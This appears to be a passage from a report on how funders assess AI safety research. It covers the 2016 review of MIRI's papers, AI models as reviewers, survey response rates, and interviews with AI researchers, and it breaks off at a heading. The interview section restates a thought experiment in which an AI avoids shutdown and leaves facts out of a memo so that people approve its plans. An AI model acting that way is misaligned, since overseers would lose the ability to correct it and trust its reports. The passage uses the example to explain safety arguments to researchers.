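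Such disagreement is normal. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which separate committees judged the same submissions. In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Each MIRI paper had only one or two external reviewers, so any single verdict could easily have been the opposite. The general lack of enthusiasm is more reliable, because several people responded that way separately.

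The self-checking paper was the exception. Its external reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone. The two advisers who reviewed it said they were not well qualified to judge its technical quality, and both doubted that the problem would matter for real AI systems. One thought the paper about as promising as other safety research, and the other thought it less promising. The funder needed the external reviewer for a reliable opinion on the technical quality, and the advisers to learn that informed people doubted the work's usefulness.

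On relevance, the advisers generally did not think solving the problems in the agenda would be crucial for reducing the risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the use of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has advanced rapidly since then, which makes this look like a good judgement. But the staff held their conclusion about relevance more tentatively than the one about progress, and some advisers thought versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable if pursued well.

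### The $500,000 grant

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal.

Many of the reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with its papers. MIRI had described the alignment problem in detail as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else had, and had helped other researchers whose work the staff thought useful. The staff also wanted more people, and more kinds of people, working on the risk. They gave some weight to the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. They were also unsure of their technical assessment, partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

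Even after the review, the staff felt they could justify any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year. They settled on a figure that would signal their attitude accurately, close to what they expected to give stronger academic groups. The review led them to reject the larger grant, but it couldn't help them decide how much to pay for a small chance that an unusual approach was right. More reviews of the same papers probably wouldn't have helped either.

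### MIRI's advance objection

Beckstead had asked Soares to predict the reviews before anyone wrote them, and to say which results would be informative. This was a good idea, because criticism is much easier to explain away after reading it. Soares replied with probabilities that external reviewers would call each paper "good", "bad" or "meh".

| Item | Soares's probability of "good" from external reviewers | What the reviewers thought |
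|---|---|---|
| Self-checking paper | 10% | Impressive, an important milestone |
| Probability paper | 20% | Neither external reviewer was impressed |
| Delay paper | 8% | Both external reviewers saw little significance |
| Unfinished draft | 25% | Very mixed |

Soares was right about the general mood but gave a low probability to the one clear success. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the delay paper's result incorrect. One reviewer then wrote that the proof had problems, so its validity had not been established. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

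His broader objection was that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this was probably true whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If he was right, the funder could learn very little from the bad reviews. Suppose good work would leave reviewers unimpressed 80% of the time, and weak work 95% of the time. A funder that began with even odds should then put the chance that the work is weak at only 54% after bad reviews. If good work would leave reviewers unimpressed only 30% of the time, the same reviews should raise that chance to 76%. These percentages are invented, but they show that the objection depends on how often good work would fail to impress reviewers. Correctly predicting bad reviews does not help settle that, since someone who knew the work was weak would have made the same prediction.

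Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, made a related point in comments that the funder saw before the reviews. He expected useful safety techniques to have very simple cores that reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves, and he expected much of the benefit to come from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were unsolved. This is a fair criticism of the review form, which asked how long a graduate student would need to reproduce the results. But by Yudkowsky's standard, some of the other failings that reviewers described are more serious than an easy proof. One reviewer of the probability paper could not see why MIRI had chosen its definition of good reasoning, and a reviewer of the delay paper found the reasons for its set-up poorly explained.

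### Telling weak work from work that needs a long explanation

If the main problem is a lack of explanation, we would expect critics to misdescribe the work and to think better of it as they come to understand it. The published reviews give some support to this. The first external reviewer of the delay paper asked why MIRI had not used the simplest standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares answered that the paper included an example built to make that method fail. One adviser could only speculate about why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty. Soares had predicted this, saying he would be very surprised if an adviser fully understood both MIRI's reasons and the result and still thought the result irrelevant.

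But reviewers who came to understand a paper better did not always rate it higher. After talking to the other reviewers, the same adviser added a long note about a link to safety that they had missed at first, and still rated the paper as having no special relevance or as less promising than usual. Soares also accepted many of the criticisms. He wrote that he agreed with "pretty much all" of the second external review of the delay paper, in which the reviewer said the paper added very little to existing knowledge.

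The most informed people were divided. Christiano was relatively optimistic, but Dewey was not persuaded after 100 hours of study. In 2017 Dewey estimated a roughly 10% chance that a mature version of this research would significantly help people build safe AI, beyond what other work would achieve. Few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, but the handful he knew who had examined it seriously thought well of it. He therefore blamed the general lack of interest on poor communication. But he knew of no similar group of machine learning researchers who had examined the rest of the agenda and become enthusiastic about it.

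A funder can use this comparison elsewhere by asking whether people who have studied the work closely rate it higher than people who have only glanced at it. The answer can mislead, because people who already like an idea are more willing to spend weeks on it. The best evidence would come from someone who started out sceptical, or at least neutral, and was paid to study the work long enough to understand it.

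MIRI (2016) called the reviews generally negative and the objections reasonable, but argued that the probability and delay papers had led directly to logical induction, a more significant result. It wrote that if reviewers could not see this, it might have explained the papers poorly, or their importance might be hard to judge from the papers alone.

A later public exchange revealed a more basic misunderstanding between Soares and the funder's staff. A critic of MIRI said he struggled to imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before. Soares replied that he had meant to warn the funder that these papers were poor evidence of MIRI's technical ability, whoever reviewed them. He thought the hard part had been noticing which ideas to formalise, and said the proof in the delay paper had taken less than a week. The staff had thought he meant only that the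 external reviews would be uninformative, so they gave the advisers' reviews considerable weight.

The choice of papers had made this worse. The funder wanted to know whether additional staff would do valuable work, so it asked for a selection that favoured newer researchers. It also wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have contributed to. MIRI had submitted another paper, which Soares thought had at least a 40% chance of a good verdict from external reviewers, but the funder decided not to review it. The criteria were sensible for judging new recruits, but they made the sample a poor guide to the best work MIRI could do.

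Soares also blamed himself. Dewey had asked which specific failures in advanced AI the research would prevent, and Soares had tried to answer, although MIRI mostly did not choose its problems that way. Midway through the process, Dewey wrote down what he had understood, which revealed many misunderstandings. Soares thought he should have asked Dewey to explain MIRI's views back to him much earlier. Any funder can do this with little effort by having reviewers write a page on what the researchers are trying to do and why, which the researchers correct before the reviewers give a verdict. If the reviewers still see no value in the work after both sides accept the summary, poor explanation is much less likely to be the reason.

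### The 2017 renewal

About a year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the $1.5 million it had turned down. One reason was that by then it had made several other grants for work on AI risk, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

The other reason was a new, very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. The researcher was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in the field, and was rated as outstanding by at least one of the funder's close advisers. The staff had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. On balance, the advisers' opinions still left the staff sceptical of the research, but the staff now thought there was a much stronger case that it had "a nontrivial chance of turning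 out to be extremely valuable".

One favourable review helped justify giving much more money, despite many earlier lukewarm ones, partly because it concerned a different and better result. It also bore on a different question. To judge whether work is probably valuable, a funder should look at the balance of opinion. But when it is deciding whether to back a long shot, one well-informed enthusiast can matter more than several people who are mildly unimpressed, because good long shots often look unpromising to most experts. The staff wrote that they would not generally make such a grant to a laboratory on this basis alone, and that MIRI's history and unusual perspective also counted.

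A funder that keeps looking for an eminent supporter will eventually find one for almost anything. The value of the review therefore depends on how many similar people had already read the logical induction paper and been unconvinced, which the announcement didn't disclose. A funder in this position should decide in advance how many people it will ask, and publish that number with the favourable review.

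### Close advisers and independent outsiders

The four advisers knew the arguments about AI risk and could discuss them with the staff for hours, but they were less independent. As MIRI pointed out in its announcement, all four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the funder had said it wanted to support work on the problems in that paper. So when the advisers compared MIRI's agenda with other approaches, one of those approaches was an agenda they had helped to write. When the review form asked for better ways to tackle the problem, one adviser listed papers by Christiano and Steinhardt, among others, and admitted that the list was "very biased".

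Their judgement may still be right. People write agendas about the problems they think matter most, so anyone with a considered view on relevance is likely to have a favourite approach. But the four advisers also shared the funder's intuition that safety research works best in close contact with the most advanced machine learning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same view separately.

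The external reviewers did not have these ties, and the funder kept their names out of the published reviews, so they could criticise MIRI freely. But they often knew little outside their own specialism. One said they had looked at two or three other MIRI papers "not very carefully", and warned the funder to be very sceptical of their impressions. Outsiders can also have rival interests. The same reviewer disclosed working on a neighbouring topic, which they found more interesting than MIRI's.

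The review combined the two groups sensibly on technical quality. Outsiders and advisers reached similar conclusions, and the outsiders had no obvious reason to share the funder's preferences. The funder had no such check on relevance, because it asked only its own staff and advisers. It could have added someone who knew the arguments about risk well but favoured neither MIRI's approach nor that of *Concrete Problems*. Such people were scarce in 2016 and are much easier to find now, although many of them depend on the same few funders.

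Since few outside experts have much time, it is probably better to pay one of them to study a research programme for two weeks than to ask eight to read a paper each. Eight single-paper reviews are enough if the funder only wants to know whether the proofs are correct.

### AI models as technical reviewers

AI models can now do part of what the external reviewers did in 2016. Google gave authors access to a reviewing tool before they submitted papers to two computer science conferences. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports a survey of those authors. One in ten respondents at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, said the tool had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix, as did more than one in three at ICML, a large machine learning conference. The gaps in MIRI's delay paper were errors of this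 kind. The tool also makes mistakes. Only 56% of the STOC respondents and 65% of the ICML respondents found its feedback mostly or entirely factual.

How people use a model strongly affects the results. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) reports that simply asking a model to check a proof often produces a superficial review or invented errors. The Google researchers got better results by having the model write a review, criticize its own findings, verify each step and then revise.

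The largest test so far suggests that AI models judge technical quality better than importance. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI conference added one AI review to each of 22,977 submissions. Generating them all took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. On a five-point scale, authors and conference reviewers rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones at identifying technical errors. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly.

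Biswas and colleagues found the same pattern when they had a model insert faults into published papers. Their system caught 76% of the faults in technical correctness but only 45% of the faults in how the papers treated significance. The survey is less reliable, because people chose whether to respond, and OpenAI had donated the computing. Only 14% of the conference reviewers who answered said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

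Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to rate nearly 3,000 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 60% of the criticisms from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of those from each paper's best human reviewer. The comparison probably favors the model, because the team limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews contained about nine on average. People would presumably score higher if they could submit only their best five. The AI reviewers also had a limited grasp of the methods accepted in particular subfields, and knowledge of those methods is much of what a funder pays a specialist for.

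Different models also tend to produce the same criticisms. Two AI reviewers shared 21% of their criticisms, compared with only 3% for two human reviewers. A funder that consults three models therefore gets much less than three independent opinions. Newer models probably make fewer errors than the ones in these studies, but it is unclear whether they differ more from one another.

Evidence on grant applications is weaker. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports an average correlation of only 0.22 between models' scores and experts' scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best result, 0.33, came from a model that saw only titles and summaries, so it couldn't have closely checked the proposed methods. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), a larger study of 2,267 British applications, found that individual scores were inaccurate,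 but averaged and ranked scores agreed somewhat with the experts. Models might therefore help to pick out the weakest applications or replace one of several reviewers. The British study used fairly small models that anyone can download, so leading models can probably do better. Agreement with experts is also an imperfect target, because experts often disagree with one another.

None of these studies tested whether a model can judge if a piece of safety research would reduce AI risk. For now, it makes sense to have models check proofs, code and earlier literature before a leading researcher sees the work, so that the researcher can spend the hour on whether the problem is worth solving. Funders also need to ask human reviewers how they use AI, because two outsiders paid for independent opinions could both submit the output of the same model. Pangram Labs, cited in *Intelligence Is Not the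 Bottleneck* (2026), estimated that AI had fully written about 21% of the official reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference.

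## Getting replies from busy researchers

The people best able to judge safety research already spend a lot of time judging other research. Machine learning conferences rely on volunteers to review papers, and on more senior volunteers, called area chairs, to weigh the reviews and recommend decisions. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions to the conference grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. The conference needed 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs in 2025, so the average area chair handled about 13 papers.

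The other large conferences are similar. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 submissions to its 2026 meeting and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, or about four reviews each. ICML was probably larger, with roughly 25,000 submissions. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reported that its organisers had rejected 497 papers, about 2% of the total, because 398 reviewers had broken the rules on using language models. If a careful review takes half a day, four take two working days, and many researchers review for several conferences a year.

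Su and Su write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that submissions are growing exponentially while the pool of high-quality reviewers grows much more slowly. Conferences have responded partly by making people review. ICML expects authors with four or more submissions to review unless exempt, and a professor with many students can easily reach four. In 2025 NeurIPS rejected 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers on language processing, apologised in *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* for raising workloads without enough warning, including for people who had asked for a light load. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, a volunteer describes getting 16 papers, more than at any earlier conference, and squeezing the work into weekdays and weekends.

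Tired people also give worse answers. The NeurIPS organisers noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, while staying silent or critical in private discussions with the area chair. A funder should expect the same, because a researcher who says the plan "sounds reasonable" at the end of a call may mostly want the call to end.

Requests from companies, governments and journalists are harder to count, but the best-known researchers probably get the most. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that public debate about AI amplifies a few technology leaders and prominent scientists. Those scientists are often the ones a funder would like to consult. A company can pay them well and a government can offer them influence over policy, so a small, little-known non-profit is at a disadvantage.

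### Introductions and cold emails

Open Philanthropy's staff requested 35 conversations in 2016 and had 25 of them within a couple of months, a surprisingly high 71%. Some of the other ten requests may still have been pending when Karnofsky published the figures. About three-quarters of the conversations (18 or 19) were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest were with students and junior researchers.

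They did this mainly through people they already knew. Karnofsky wrote that they were generally within "a couple of degrees of separation" of the researchers they approached. Several staff members had strong relationships with researchers at top institutions, and Daniel Dewey had met others while working on the 2015 grant competition.

Emails to strangers get replies much less often. Arkose, a small non-profit that tried to bring experienced machine learning professionals into safety research, invited 200 to 500 of them a week to book a call, and 2.3% of those invited replied. At that rate, 25 conversations would take about 1,090 invitations, around 31 times as many as Open Philanthropy's 35.

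An organiser who needs 25 conversations from cold emails should probably plan for more than 1,090 invitations, because some people who reply never have a call. Arkose spoke to 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025, but it attributed only 179 of those calls to direct emails to authors at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. If it had sent 200 invitations every week for those 18 months, it would have sent about 15,600, and only 1.1% would have led to a call. This is a rough check because Arkose may have sent fewer emails in its early months.

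The comparison with Open Philanthropy isn't a fair test of introductions, because the two organisations differed in almost every other way. Open Philanthropy picked a few dozen people individually and asked for their advice, which is flattering. It also had a lot of money to give away, which gave researchers a good reason to talk to it. Arkose chose people from a large database and offered to help them change what they worked on, which many of them presumably did not want. The requests were also at least eight years apart, and researchers get no less email now than they did in 2016. Introductions probably explain a good part of the gap, but exactly how much is unknown.

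The 71% also doesn't account for the time and goodwill that introductions require. Open Philanthropy's staff had spent years getting to know people, and anyone who makes an introduction uses up some goodwill. A new organisation can send 1,090 emails in a week, but it would need much longer to build that network.

### Arkose's calls and closure

Arkose's calls lasted 37 minutes on average and ranged from 10 to 79 minutes. Its staff explained the case for catastrophic risk from AI, related safety research to the person's expertise, and suggested specific jobs, grants or courses. They could also introduce people to one of 41 experts in AI safety. Only 4% of participants had a second or third call, though 114 set themselves goals for Arkose to check on later.

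Of the 311 participants, 52% gave feedback straight after their first call, and 78% of those said that it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That means about 126 people, or 41% of all participants, reported this benefit. If everyone who didn't give feedback had also benefited, the figure would be 89%. The true figure is probably nearer 41%, since people who got little out of a call have less reason to fill in a form about it.

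"Accelerated" could also refer to a small change in timing. In an earlier fundraising appeal, Arkose wrote that bringing forward a senior professional's involvement by one to three months would be a great outcome. Its follow-up survey six months after the calls showed people taking various further steps, but Arkose kept individual cases private to protect the participants. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of them did safety research they would not otherwise have done.

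The appeal was for $200,000, which together with Arkose's remaining funds would have paid for another year and 300 to 800 more calls. Each call would have cost $250 to $670, or slightly more counting the remaining funds. Arkose applied to all the major funders interested in this kind of work, and several said it was close to meeting their bar. It closed in 2025 because none of them gave it enough to continue. Most gave little or no explanation. Arkose guessed that they might have worried about clumsy outreach putting senior people off AI safety, a concern similar to Karnofsky's in 2016.

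The closure is weak evidence about whether the calls worked, because the funders' reasons are unknown. It is also uncertain how far Arkose's experience applies to leading researchers. The organisation aimed to reach professors as well as engineers, but described the people it spoke to as mid-career. A famous researcher gets many more such emails and is probably less likely to want career advice from a stranger.

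### Non-response bias

A low response rate is expensive. Worse, it can cause non-response bias, the error that arises when people who reply hold different views from those who do not.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of researchers are sceptical about AI risk, and that sceptics answer 1% of invitations while everyone else answers 4%. An organiser who sends 10,000 invitations would get 40 replies from the 4,000 sceptics and 240 from the other 6,000 researchers. Sceptics would then make up only 14% of the 280 replies, and the organiser would conclude that the field is much less sceptical than it is. Sending another 10,000 invitations would double the number of replies but leave the sceptics' share at 14%.

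The size of the error depends on how much more willing the other researchers are to reply. The results below assume that 40% of the field are sceptics.

| Other researchers' reply rate, compared with sceptics' | Sceptics' share of the replies |
|---|---|
| The same | 40% |
| Twice as high | 25% |
| Three times as high | 18% |
| Four times as high | 14% |

A fourfold difference may be too pessimistic in some settings. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI Authors: Six Parts in Pictures*, one commenter thought even a threefold difference was implausibly large for a survey that its organisers had presented as being about "progress in AI". That seems reasonable for a neutral invitation, but sceptics have a much clearer reason to delete an email that offers a conversation about catastrophic risk.

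The high-profile likely sceptics who turned Open Philanthropy down in 2016 raise the same problem. The staff did speak to "a couple" of highly sceptical researchers. If that means two, then 2 of the 25, or 8%, were highly sceptical. If all ten of the missing people were too, the figure would be 12 of 35, or 34%. That is a large difference, although in either case most of the 35 were not highly sceptical. With a response rate of 2.3%, a similar calculation would be useless, because the missing 97.7% could hold almost any mixture of views.

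This range applies only to the 35 people the staff chose to approach. Researchers whom nobody at Open Philanthropy could reach through a friend of a friend may have been more sceptical. A head count also understates the loss when a famous sceptic declines, since that person may know the strongest objections and have a lot of influence over colleagues.

### Response rates in surveys of AI researchers

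Surveys provide better evidence on who replies, because their organisers keep careful counts. The best documented is by AI Impacts, a research group that has received money from Open Philanthropy. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the group tried to contact everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. It had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, or 15%. Participants got $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for a survey that took a median of about 16 minutes.

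Earlier surveys of similar groups had slightly higher response rates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 21% response rate for a 2016 survey. In 2019, 524 of 3,030 researchers (17%) took part in the survey described in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021). AI Impacts also had a 17% response rate in 2022, according to the journal version of its results (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

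The largest newer survey had a lower completion rate. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, offering no payment and sending two reminders. They reported a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5,318 people, about 5%, completed it, compared with about 14% of the people AI Impacts contacted the year before. After exclusions, the analysis used 4,260 responses. The lack of payment may explain some of the difference, but O'Donovan and colleagues also contacted a broader range of people, including social scientists and scientists who only used AI in their work.

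Some smaller surveys have asked more directly about safety. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities for AI reliability and security, got answers from only 53 experts despite extensive outreach. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had 111 participants and an estimated response rate of 10%, and warns that people sceptical of AI safety may have been less inclined to take part.

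To check the AI Impacts survey for bias, Grace, Stewart and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and those in industry were 61% as likely. These figures imply response rates of roughly 10% and 9%. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents to the 2019 survey also had lower h-indexes (a measure that combines a researcher's output and citations) than those who did not respond, and more often worked in universities. Mass invitations therefore tend to miss the highly cited and industry researchers a funder most wants to hear from.

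Seniority made little difference to the views of those who replied. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 58% of all participants gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if machines came to outperform people at every task. The share was 59% among those with at least 1,000 citations and 56% among those with at least 10,000. It fell to 48% among people who had spent 20 years or more in their field, so the longest-serving researchers may be somewhat less worried. But we can't tell from this comparison what the highly cited researchers who ignored the survey thought.

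Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered critics of their response rates in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people could not have known that the survey included questions about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few left when the subject came up. Participants who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as participants overall. This evidence is a good reply to the charge that people already worried about AI risk inflated the results, but a weaker reply to the charge that sceptics stayed away, because some sceptics may have recognised the survey from earlier years or looked at the links in the invitation.

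There is very little direct evidence about people who refuse. In its 2024 survey, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only 12 people used it, out of tens of thousands contacted. Two of the 12 said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from existing problems.

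*Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012. One prominent speaker refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire", which the speaker thought ignored the failure of all work in AI. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents by personal email and got three more answers. All three expected human-level AI earlier than the average participant in their group, though one would expect later dates if sceptics had stayed away. But the three who replied may have been the least hostile of the 28.

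Surveys can get different results because they ask different questions, not only because different people reply. O'Donovan and colleagues asked people to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and only 3% gave an answer about existential risk. This can be consistent with AI Impacts' very different-sounding results, because a researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about criminals misusing AI next year. A funder comparing the two surveys should check the wording of the questions before blaming non-response bias.

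### Ways to get more replies

Given Open Philanthropy's results, introductions are the obvious first choice for reaching a small number of senior people. However, an organiser's friends may mostly introduce people who agree with them. One remedy is to list the names first, including known sceptics, and then work out who could introduce each person. Sceptics who agree to talk are also good people to ask for further names, because their colleagues are less likely to dismiss a request that comes through them.

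Payment is the best-supported way to get researchers to answer surveys. Before its main survey in 2023, AI Impacts offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts decided to pay everyone, including those it had first offered nothing. The payment worked out to almost $190 an hour, and Grace put the total at about $100,000.

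Payment is less clearly effective with leading researchers, many of whom would not notice an extra $50. But Gates, a Stanford researcher whose cold emails asking for interviews usually got a response rate of under 5%, expected that the researchers chosen individually would have refused without payment. A larger fee might help, and it at least shows that the organiser takes the person's time seriously. A funder should pay the same amount whatever the researcher concludes, and say so in the invitation.

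Reminders take almost no effort and seem to work well. In 2022, AI Impacts got responses from about 8% to 9% of people at first and about 17% after several reminders. The 2023 survey included at least four reminders, most of them within about a week. That many would annoy a famous professor whom the organiser hopes to consult for years, but one polite reminder is unlikely to.

A prestigious affiliation may matter less than organisers hope. Grace varied the logos and affiliations in the 2022 invitations, including Oxford, MIRI and no logo at all, and saw no systematic difference in responses. She changed other parts of the emails at the same time, so this was not a careful experiment. The emails also only asked researchers to fill in a survey, and researchers might care more about who is asking when the request is for an hour of conversation.

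There is only weak evidence that shorter requests get more replies, though they make sense for people with a dozen papers to assess. The 2016 survey took 12 minutes and had a higher response rate than the 16-minute survey in 2023, but differences in payment, in who was invited and in the size of the mailing may also have affected the result. A researcher can more easily agree to answer one precise question about a two-page summary than to join an open-ended call, and can answer it in writing between meetings. It also helps to avoid the weeks when reviews are due at the main conferences, which publish their timetables in advance.

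Another option is to ask people in person. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, approached randomly selected attendees at AI conferences in 2018 and emailed a survey to those who agreed to take part. They collected 406 addresses and got 164 complete responses, or 40%. At the two mainstream conferences, ICML and IJCAI, 119 of 286 people completed it, which is 42%. (The paper gives 37.5% for this group, but that is the figure for the third conference, which was specifically about human-level AI.)

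This is far better than any of the email surveys, but the 40% excludes people who refused on the spot. If half the people approached refused, the true yield was about 20%, still more than AI Impacts got with payment. Conferences are probably most useful for reaching ordinary researchers. Leading researchers attend too, but they are hard to catch between talks and often surrounded by people who want something, so it is better to arrange a short meeting beforehand.

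There is no comparable test of whether confidentiality increases replies, although organisers use it widely. AI Impacts promised to anonymise its results, and Open Philanthropy held its 2016 conversations in confidence. Confidentiality probably helps most with company employees, who were the least likely to answer AI Impacts' survey and whose employers often restrict what they say in public. However, it prevents outsiders from checking how fairly the organiser has reported the conversations. An organiser can reduce this problem by publishing how many people it approached, how many declined and how many of the rest disagreed with its plans, without naming anyone.

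## What changes researchers' minds: conversations, reading and events

An hour with a researcher can change their opinion, change their research plans or win their public support, and any of these can happen without the others. Hinton (2024), in his Nobel *Banquet speech*, called for urgent research on how to keep superhuman systems from wanting to take control. He had changed his opinion and was giving public support, but he had already retired from Google and had little research of his own left to redirect. A doctoral student who takes up a safety topic because their supervisor has a grant for it has changed research plans, perhaps without changing their opinion. Most of the evidence is about opinions, with much less on research plans and almost none on public support.

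### What one conversation can do

The best-documented conversations are those of Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates found 92 of them through papers submitted to NeurIPS or ICML. The other five were generally more senior people whose opinions on safety Gates particularly wanted. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) describes how Gates sent cold emails, paid participants and talked to each by video for 40 to 60 minutes. The invitation mentioned the benefits and risks of AI but not AI safety. Gates thought the low response rate had tilted the sample towards "friendly, sociable people" who had time to talk or wanted the money.

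Few of the 97 were leading researchers. They included 38 doctoral students and only three full professors.

Gates put two arguments to them, using an imagined AI chief executive. In the goal argument, the AI is told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Engineers find it hard to turn such wishes into mathematics, so a very capable system might pursue something slightly different from what its designers meant. In the shutdown argument, the same system notices that its plans fail whenever people switch it off. It also needs people to approve its plans based on a one-page memo, so it leaves out whatever might make them refuse. It would do this even without a survival instinct, because staying on and getting approval help with almost any goal.

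For each argument, 55 people said at some point that it was valid. That count is generous, since at least 18 of those who accepted the goal argument also called it invalid at another point in the conversation. Objectors to the goal argument said that ordinary AI development would solve the problem, that testing would catch failures, or that people are not perfectly aligned with one another either. Objectors to the shutdown argument usually said that nobody would design a system's goals that way or that people would supervise it. Seventeen participants were more worried about people misusing AI.

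Thirty interviewees said that AI with such general abilities would never exist, though nine of them also gave a date for it in the same conversation. Only about a third of those who expected it thought it would come within 50 years. ChatGPT came out about nine months after the interviews, and organisers will hear "never" less often now.

In July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the 97 participants to ask whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) said yes. The high reply rate rules out much non-response bias among those emailed, which is a clear advantage over Arkose's feedback forms. But the 11 participants Gates did not email included all five of the senior people chosen individually, so the 51% figure covers only ordinary conference authors, most of them early in their careers.

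This result is also weaker evidence of persuasion than it sounds. Participants were reporting on themselves to the person who had interviewed and paid them, and they were not asked which way their beliefs had moved. Of those who had accepted the goal argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others, so some people evidently found the conversation memorable without accepting the argument. The study also had no comparison group, and AI researchers' beliefs may change over five months even without an interview.

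Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview. The 24 who said yes were much more likely than the rest to report a lasting effect months later. An organiser could end every call with this quick question. However, Gates tended to skip it with people who seemed frustrated, so the 41% who said yes is too high for the whole group.

Gates thought that established researchers need a real dialogue because they have to fit a new idea into a worldview they have already worked out. Gates also suspected that interviewers need some standing in the field, and that being friendly and having a Stanford post had helped. This is plausible, but Gates did all 97 interviews, so there is no other interviewer to compare with.

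### What researchers like to read

Gates also ran a small test of introductory materials on AI risk. About 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR read or watched the same eight pieces in a set order. They rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

Jacob Steinhardt's essays on how larger AI systems can behave in qualitatively new ways ranked first on all three measures. A talk by Gates about the interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman for his fellow specialists in language processing came next. Pieces by John Schulman of OpenAI and Stuart Russell ranked in the middle. Paul Christiano's talk on alignment research ranked lower, and the two least popular were an essay by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power. In their comments, participants asked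 to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or extinction.

These results could reflect the authors' status, the style of the texts or their content. Status can't be the whole explanation, because Russell and Christiano were both better known in the field than Gates, but their pieces ranked below Gates's talk. However, Gates was also running the test, so participants may have been polite about that talk. Status may matter more at the bottom of the list, since neither Cotra nor Carlsmith had made a career in machine learning research.

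Style explains the comments better, because the popular texts were generally more technical. But the two least popular texts were also among the most direct about catastrophe, so readers may have preferred the gentler ones because they made weaker claims. If so, an organiser who sends only popular texts may get researchers to agree about a milder problem than the one the organiser wants them to work on.

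Because the eight texts differ in all these ways, we cannot tell which explanation is right by comparing them. An organiser could test the explanations separately by showing researchers one text under different names, as Huber and colleagues did with the finance manuscript, and by having one author write a mild and a strong version. Gates's test measured only how people rated the texts, and people can enjoy an essay without changing their minds, so the organiser would also need to measure opinions before and after reading.

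Delivery may also matter. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, found that detailed arguments like Cotra's usually worked well in person. A listener who finds a step speculative can say so and get an answer, whereas a reader just gives the essay a low score.

### From opinions to research plans

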